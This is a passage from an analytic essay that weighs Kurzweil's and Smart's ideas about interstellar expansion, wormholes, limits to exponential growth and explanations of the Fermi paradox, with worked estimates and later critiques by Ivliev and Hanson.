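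His other route is a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel joining two distant places. In 1988 the physicists Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever described how a very advanced civilization might enlarge a subatomic wormhole, hold it open, and carry one end away by ship. In an example Kurzweil takes from Thorne, the ship flies 25 light-years to the star Vega at 99.995 percent of the speed of light. Its clocks run 100 times slower than clocks on Earth, so the trip takes three months for the crew. Clocks at the two ends of the tunnel stay synchronized when compared through it, so somebody on Earth could also step through to Vega three months after the ship leaves. Kurzweil adds that a tunnel a few microns wide would be enough for nanobots.

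General relativity permits this in theory. Holding the tunnel open would require negative energy in amounts that nobody knows how to produce, and nobody has observed the subatomic wormholes the engineers would start from. Morris and his colleagues pointed out that moving one end could also turn the tunnel into a time machine, which many physicists take as a sign that such tunnels are physically impossible.

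In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil calls getting around the speed of light "highly speculative", and in the sixth he says he would bet on someone managing it within a couple of hundred years. His main argument is that a vastly superior intelligence will find a loophole if one exists, which may well be true but is no reason to think one does.

### Why expansion ends the exponential

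If the speed of light does hold, expansion cannot sustain the growth that was supposed to drive it. After $t$ years at light speed, a civilization can have reached a volume of

$$V(t) = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi (ct)^3.$$

Between year 1,000 and year 2,000, this volume grows 8-fold. Over the same period, a quantity that doubles every decade doubles 100 times and grows about $10^{30}$-fold. The volume's doubling time also increases, from about 260 years after 1,000 years of expansion to about 260,000 years after a million.

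The shortage would come early. There are about four stars in every thousand cubic light-years around the Sun. A generous estimate assumes that the civilization can use each star as soon as light from Earth could reach it, and that it starts out needing one solar system's worth of matter. If its needs double every decade, the supply of stars keeps up for about 160 years and then falls behind permanently. If they double every year, the civilization needs 19 solar systems' worth of matter before its first probe reaches the nearest star.

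Wormholes would only delay the point at which a civilization runs out of matter. The observable universe contains ordinary matter equal to roughly $10^{23}$ Suns, which is 76 doublings of the Sun's mass. A civilization that had filled its own solar system, had instant access to everything else, and kept doubling every year would use up all of this matter within a human lifetime. Without wormholes, it would never reach most of the universe, because cosmic expansion has already carried about 95 percent of the galaxies we can see permanently out of range.

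Kurzweil concedes the main point when he writes that the exponential growth of computation "will hit a wall during the twenty-second century" whether or not the speed of light holds. He mentions engineering new universes as a way to continue, but notes that no theory of many universes allows communication between them beyond passing on physical laws and constants. Smart's path also has a limit, at the smallest physical scale, and by Lloyd's formula compression stops adding operations well before reaching it. Expansion would bring an enormous one-time gain followed by slow growth, which is a good reason to expand but has little to do with accelerating returns.

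Critics of both men doubt that the curve will get even that far. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess compares exponential growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which stops either when it has used up its fuel or when the explosion blows the fuel apart. Kurzweil's wall is the first kind of ending. He says much less about the second, in which growth wrecks the conditions it depends on long before the solar system is full. Bess also objects to comparing the universe to an acorn growing into an oak, a criticism that applies even better to Smart's comparison of the universe to an embryo than to Kurzweil's view.

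In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the science writer Adam Becker objects to Kurzweil's use of an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. The objection is even stronger against the sixth epoch. Kurzweil has a century of data on the price of computing but none on interstellar travel, yet he calls the saturation of the universe "our ultimate fate".

### Reasons to go and reasons to stay

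Kurzweil argues for spreading outward because more matter and energy allow more thought. Safety is another reason, though he doesn't press it. Suppose a civilization in one place has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed every million years. Its chance of lasting a billion years is about 0.004 percent. With three separate sites, any of which can rebuild the others, the chance rises to 99.9 percent. This assumes the disasters are independent, as supernovae far apart would be. A war between the sites, or a flaw that every copy shares, could still destroy all three.

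Expansion would also take very little energy by a star's standards. Ignoring losses in the launcher, sending off a trillion micron-sized nanobots at 99 percent of light speed takes as much energy as the Sun emits in five trillionths of a second. A civilization with a star's power could therefore send probes even if it had little reason to, so Smart has to show more than that the stars are of little use.

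Smart offers two reasons an advanced civilization would stay home. The first is that a mind able to model the universe would have little left to learn from looking at it. Kurzweil once came close to agreeing. In 2001 he wrote that an advanced civilization would have no unmet material needs and would value only knowledge, which makes it hard to see why it would fill the universe with computers. By 2005 he had added matter and energy to the things such a civilization might come looking for. Smart's argument also conflicts with his own hope that civilizations will each learn something different and share it when they meet. If he is right, the most interesting things in the universe are other civilizations, and a model built at home would leave them out.

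Smart's other reason, delay, is better, and it is stronger still when applied to control. At the speed of thought he expects of machines, a message to the nearest star and back would seem to take 60 million years. A colony could change beyond recognition before the home civilization received a reply. With very little effort, the home civilization would have created a neighbor with a whole star's resources, whose goals it could neither predict nor correct. A cautious civilization might well decide against that, although one that cared more about survival than control could reasonably go ahead. Working wormholes would remove the delay and most of the danger, so if Kurzweil turned out to be right about them, Smart would lose his best argument for staying home.

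## Why the sky is silent: everyone has left, or no one is there

If other civilizations arose before ours, some of them have already stayed home or spread out. The Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion stars, but it is more than ten billion years old, so an early civilization would have had time to reach all of them. Yet astronomers have found no trace of one. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950, "Where is everybody?" Kurzweil thinks there are probably no other civilizations, while Smart thinks there have been a great many and that the older ones have left.

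### Kurzweil's argument that we are first

Kurzweil once believed in a crowded universe. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that he had until recently shared the assumption behind SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that so many stars must include many with advanced technology. The argument that changed his mind appears in the 2001 essay and again in *The Singularity Is Near*:

1. Within a few centuries of inventing computers, a civilization saturates its own neighborhood and then expands at close to the speed of light.
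2. If civilizations are common, they arose at times scattered over billions of years, so most of those ahead of us are ahead by millions of years or more.
3. Civilizations that advanced would be conspicuous.
4. We see none.
5. So there are probably none within sight, and ours is in the lead.

In 2001 he supported the fourth step with a chart of radio searches. For transmitters of $10^{25}$ watts, the searches had covered every star system within ten million light-years. He also cited the astronomer Seth Shostak's caution that a newer and far more sensitive search had looked at only 500 star systems. Kurzweil (2008), in *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, put more weight on the third step. He wrote that people compare SETI to looking for a needle in a haystack, but an advanced civilization would scatter "trillions of trillions of needles", because its computing and communication would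 give off signals whether or not it wanted to talk.

The physicist Frank Tipler had already argued in 1980 that no other intelligent beings exist, based on what self-reproducing probes could do. Kurzweil adds the law of accelerating returns, but his argument hardly depends on it. A civilization a hundred million years ahead of us would have had time to reach the stars whether that took two centuries or two hundred thousand years.

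The number of civilizations we should expect is much less certain. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil tried both optimistic and cautious guesses in the Drake equation. The equation multiplies the number of stars by the fractions that have habitable planets, life, intelligence and radio, and then by the fraction of cosmic history that a civilization spends broadcasting. The optimistic guesses give 1.25 million civilizations now broadcasting in the Milky Way, while the cautious ones give about one, which could be us.

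But the last factor counts only civilizations on the air at present, while an expanding civilization would leave traces long afterward. Without that factor, the cautious guesses give

$$10^{11}\times 0.5\times 0.1\times 0.01\times 0.05\times 0.5 = 1.25\times10^{6}$$

civilizations over the Galaxy's history. If they behaved as Kurzweil expects, we would have noticed. He therefore needs civilizations to be about a million times rarer than his own cautious guesses imply.

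Kurzweil admits that we seem very unlikely to be first, but he answers with the anthropic principle. He argues that just as the laws of physics must suit life, or nobody would be here to notice them, we must be in the lead, or we would not be here to notice that. The claim about our lead does not follow by itself, since a latecomer could notice its position just as well. It follows only if early civilizations take over the places where latecomers might evolve. Kurzweil's first premise implies something close to that, so the argument is coherent, but then it shows only that we are first in our own region.

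Kurzweil's 2005 book briefly describes Smart's "transcension" scenario, in which civilizations that have saturated their surroundings create a new universe and leave this one. Kurzweil reports Smart's suggestion that this option may be attractive enough to explain the Fermi paradox, then moves on to spaceships without replying to it specifically. His general reply to explanations of this kind is that one civilization might destroy itself or decide to hide, but billions would not all do so. This works well against explanations that depend on accidents or choices, but it is incomplete against Smart's, because Smart thinks civilizations have about as little choice about leaving as an embryo has about developing.

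### Smart's argument that they have left

Smart published his explanation in a 2002 paper, *Answering the Fermi Paradox*. In *Practical Cosmology*, Prisco (2002) summarized it for a mailing list as the claim that soon after a civilization becomes able to contact others or expand, it also becomes able to leave space-time for somewhere more attractive, and does so. Prisco liked the idea but preferred to think that aliens communicate through physics we have not discovered, or that they are already here, encoded in nanomachines. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* traces Smart's idea further back, to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who died in 1935.

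In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart rested the explanation on development:

1. Civilizations are common.
2. The same developmental process carries each one into inner space within a few centuries of its first radio signals.
3. Before it goes, a civilization has no good reason to send messages or probes.
4. Exceptions are too rare and too limited for us to have noticed.

The sky would then look empty however many civilizations the Galaxy had produced. Unlike Kurzweil's argument, Smart's depends heavily on acceleration, because a civilization that spent a million years in ordinary space before leaving could cross the Galaxy in that time at a tenth of the speed of light.

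Smart's first argument against messages is that time is short. If neighboring civilizations are 100 light-years apart, a question and its answer take 200 years. A civilization can complete three such exchanges if it has 600 years left, but only one if it has 250.

Neighbors would probably be much farther apart than that. Suppose two billion civilizations arose in the Galaxy at an even rate over ten billion years, and each left after 600 years. Only about 120 would exist at any one time, typically thousands of light-years apart. Hardly any pair could exchange a message and a reply before leaving, so this part of Smart's argument is stronger than his example suggests.

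Smart has a different objection to one-way messages, which need no answer. He wants civilizations to have different knowledge to share when they eventually meet, and a message would make its receivers more like the sender. He suggests that advanced civilizations may therefore consider one-way messages and probes unethical. This is a version of the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens know about younger civilizations but leave them to develop undisturbed.

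Messages may not reduce variety. The printing press gave readers all over Europe the same books, and they disagreed about them for centuries. A civilization that kept its own science and added someone else's might have more to contribute when the two met. A brief signal revealing only that somebody exists would teach the receiver very little, and a probe that watched in silence would teach it nothing. Smart's ethics might explain why nobody has sent us an encyclopedia, but it explains the lack of a simple greeting less well.

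### What Smart expects astronomers to find

To his credit, Smart names observations that could count against his view. He expects each civilization's radio leakage to stop reliably after about 200 years, and he estimates that 2 million to 2 billion civilizations would give us 20 to 20,000 detectable signals.

Both ends of that estimate amount to one signal for every 100,000 civilizations. Two hundred years is one hundred-thousandth of 20 million years, so the estimate works only if the civilizations all arose within about the last 20 million years. Nothing known about the Galaxy suggests such a burst. If they arose evenly over five billion years, the expected number of signals is

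$$N\times\frac{200}{5\times10^{9}},$$

which gives 0.08 for two million civilizations and 80 for two billion. At the lower end there would probably be nobody to hear.

As of 2026, no search has confirmed an artificial signal from another star, but this is weak evidence for or against either estimate. Present radio telescopes could detect leakage like that from our mobile phone networks only out to about the distance of the nearest star. They could detect a powerful radar thousands of light-years away, but only if it pointed at us while we were listening. The test also requires us to detect a signal before it stops, and a signal can stop for other reasons. Kurzweil noted in 2005 that people were moving from broadcasting to cable and optical fiber. A civilization whose leakage ended after two centuries might have entered inner space, or it might have made the same switch.

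Smart's second prediction is that planets with signs of life should be much scarcer in the inner ring of the Galaxy's habitable region than farther out. He expects that the oldest civilizations arose in that ring and that most have already left, taking their planets with them. Astronomers have not yet confirmed signs of life on any planet outside the solar system, so they have no rates to compare. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory will study planets of nearby stars, but this test needs results from thousands of light-years away. Exploding stars are more common toward the center and might sterilize planets there, so they could also explain a shortage of life.

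He also expects planets to vanish from view as the civilizations living on them compress them. Even with two billion civilizations spread over ten billion years, this would happen in the Galaxy only once every five years on average. Telescopes monitor far too few stars for astronomers to expect to see a planet disappear.

The third and most distinctive prediction concerns X-ray binaries, pairs in which a dense object, such as a black hole, pulls gas from a companion star and heats it until it emits X-rays. Smart suggests looking for pairs in which a Sun-like star is 1,000 times heavier than its black hole. That is roughly the ratio of the Sun's mass to that of all its planets, so one would expect it if a civilization had turned its planets into a black hole and begun consuming its star.

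Such a hole would weigh about as much as Jupiter. If it took in matter as fast as the pressure of its own radiation allowed, it could shine about thirty times as brightly as the Sun. Astronomers have found nothing like it. The lightest black holes they have identified are roughly three times as massive as the Sun, and in known X-ray binaries with black holes, the star is at most a few times heavier than the hole. Finding a Jupiter-mass hole would be remarkable evidence for Smart, because dying stars don't leave black holes that small. The failure to find one so far is only mild evidence against him, because a hole that wasn't taking in matter would be dark and would pull on its star just as a giant planet does.

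### How many exceptions can Smart allow?

The two explanations can be put in the same terms. Suppose that $N$ civilizations arose early enough and near enough for us to see the results, and that each had an independent chance $q$ of expanding visibly. The chance of a silent sky is

$$P(\text{silence}) = (1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}.$$

If $N$ were a million civilizations and $q$ only one in 100,000, the probability of silence would be about one in 22,000. Kurzweil assumes a large $q$ and an $N$ close to zero, while Smart assumes a large $N$ and a $q$ almost exactly zero. Silence limits only the product of $N$ and $q$, so we can't choose between the two views without other evidence about at least one of these numbers.

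Smart's explanation competes with the expansion hypothesis, the view that at least some advanced civilizations spread through space or send signals across it. Needing only some civilizations to do this gives the hypothesis a great advantage. David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, has argued that diversity should prevail among civilizations unless something enforces conformity. On that view, a few would always refuse to turn inward. Smart wrote in 2021 that intelligence everywhere "may be developmentally-fated" to enter inner space, but his explanation works only if almost every civilization does so.

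Smart argues that civilizations that resist turning inward are developmental failures, which should be very rare at so late a stage. He allows that young civilizations might broadcast briefly or do some subtle engineering in small parts of a few galaxies.

Cancer shows why rare failures can matter. A human body contains about 30 trillion cells, and nearly all of them stop dividing when they should. Yet about one person in five develops cancer, because a cell that escapes control copies itself. A civilization that escaped transcension could likewise spread by sending out probes that copy themselves. The immune system also attacks such cells, whereas civilizations that had withdrawn to the edge of a black hole could do little about one that hadn't.

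Smart could answer that colonies would transcend too. The expansion would then die out if each settlement founded fewer than one new settlement on average before leaving, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. Above that threshold, it could continue even though every settlement eventually disappears. The physicist Geoffrey Landis has proposed a similar threshold, below which colonization leaves large parts of the Galaxy empty. Smart's exceptions can therefore stay small if colonies fall below the threshold, but he needs a reason why they would, and light-speed delay alone is not enough.

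Ivliev objected in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (June 2026) that turning inward and going outward are compatible, since a civilization could do nearly all its computing at home and still send out small probes as backups. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 percent of light speed has a kinetic energy of $4.5\times10^{13}$ joules, about what one square kilometer of solar collector near the Earth would receive in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. At 1 percent of light speed, a probe could cross the Galaxy in ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

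Ivliev was partly answering Sergey Popov, who argued earlier in 2026 that civilizations guided by AI would give up galactic expansion because its main motives are prestige and romance. Popov thus gives advanced civilizations a reason to stay home that does not involve black holes. Ivliev accepts the point about prestige but thinks a rational machine would still want backups if it valued survival or knowledge. He puts the condition for sending them as

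$$pV>c,$$

where $p$ is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that ends a civilization confined to one place, $V$ is the value it puts on its survival, and $c$ is the cost of the probes. Since $c$ is tiny, he thinks a civilization would refuse only if it faced no risk or did not care about the long term.

This leaves out the chance that a backup fails and the harm that probes might do. With $s$ for the chance that the backups would save the civilization and $d$ for the expected damage from probes that go wrong, the condition becomes

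$$psV>c+d.$$

The damage could be large even if probes take few resources to build, because a colony might become a dangerous rival. Ivliev expects careful civilizations to limit replication and give probes a shutdown mechanism, but they would have to enforce those limits across light-years. Even if many civilizations refused to send probes for that reason, Smart's argument requires practically all of them to refuse, and one that sent probes would be enough for Ivliev's.

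### How much does silence tell Kurzweil?

Kurzweil's argument holds even if many civilizations stay home, as long as enough of the others expand where we could see them. The probes Ivliev describes make it harder to assume we would see that expansion, because they would be small, dormant for long periods and almost impossible to detect from another star.

Larger projects are easier to rule out. A Matrioshka brain would have to give off as heat the energy it took from its star, and a galaxy full of them would glow in the infrared. Ivliev cites a survey for such galaxies that found no obvious cases. This is good evidence against civilizations that use most of a galaxy's starlight, but weak evidence against those that use a thousandth of it.

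Ivliev nevertheless agrees with much of Kurzweil's conclusion. He thinks that no old civilization able to build cheap interstellar probes arose near enough to reach us, since even quiet expansion should have left something in or near the solar system. But he calls searches for alien artifacts underdeveloped. Nobody has inspected most asteroids, or most of the stable orbits where a 10-kilogram machine might have drifted for a million years.

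There may be few civilizations to find in any case. Ivliev describes work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who argue that uncertainty about biology makes it plausible that we are alone. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that civilizations arise around one star in 100,000 and an even chance that they arise around one in $10^{20}$. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars would then have 500,000 civilizations on average, which makes the silence look astonishing. But there would still be a 50 percent chance that ours is the only one, so the silence shouldn't surprise us.

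This supports Kurzweil's conclusion but weakens his use of the evidence. If life or intelligence may be that rare, we don't need the behavior of advanced civilizations to explain the silence. The silence then gives little support to his claim that they expand or to Smart's claim that they leave.

Kurzweil's expected speed creates another difficulty. If a civilization at distance $d$ starts expanding toward us at speed $v$, then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, we can see it coming for

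$$\Delta t = d\left(\frac{1}{v}-\frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $c$ is now the speed of light. From a billion light-years away, an expansion at half the speed of light gives a billion years of warning. At 99 percent of light speed the warning shrinks to ten million years. The faster civilizations spread, the less likely anyone is to see them before they arrive. Kurzweil accepts that civilizations whose light has not reached us would be invisible, but he still describes humanity as leading the universe. The silence supports a claim only about the region we can see.

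The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues built a model around this effect in 2021. They asked why humans appeared so early, when many stars will support habitable planets for far longer than the universe has existed. They argue that "loud" civilizations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they occupy, eventually leave no room for new ones, so any young civilization must appear early. They estimated that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and could meet us in 200 million to 2 billion years. If they are right, advanced civilizations do expand as Kurzweil predicts, but he is wrong to think that humans are ahead of the others.

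The model is even harder to reconcile with Smart's view. Hanson and his colleagues calculate that, if loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations can become loud for us to expect even one other quiet civilization in our Galaxy's whole history. By the same proportion, for the Galaxy to have two million quiet civilizations, fewer than about one in 20 billion could become loud.
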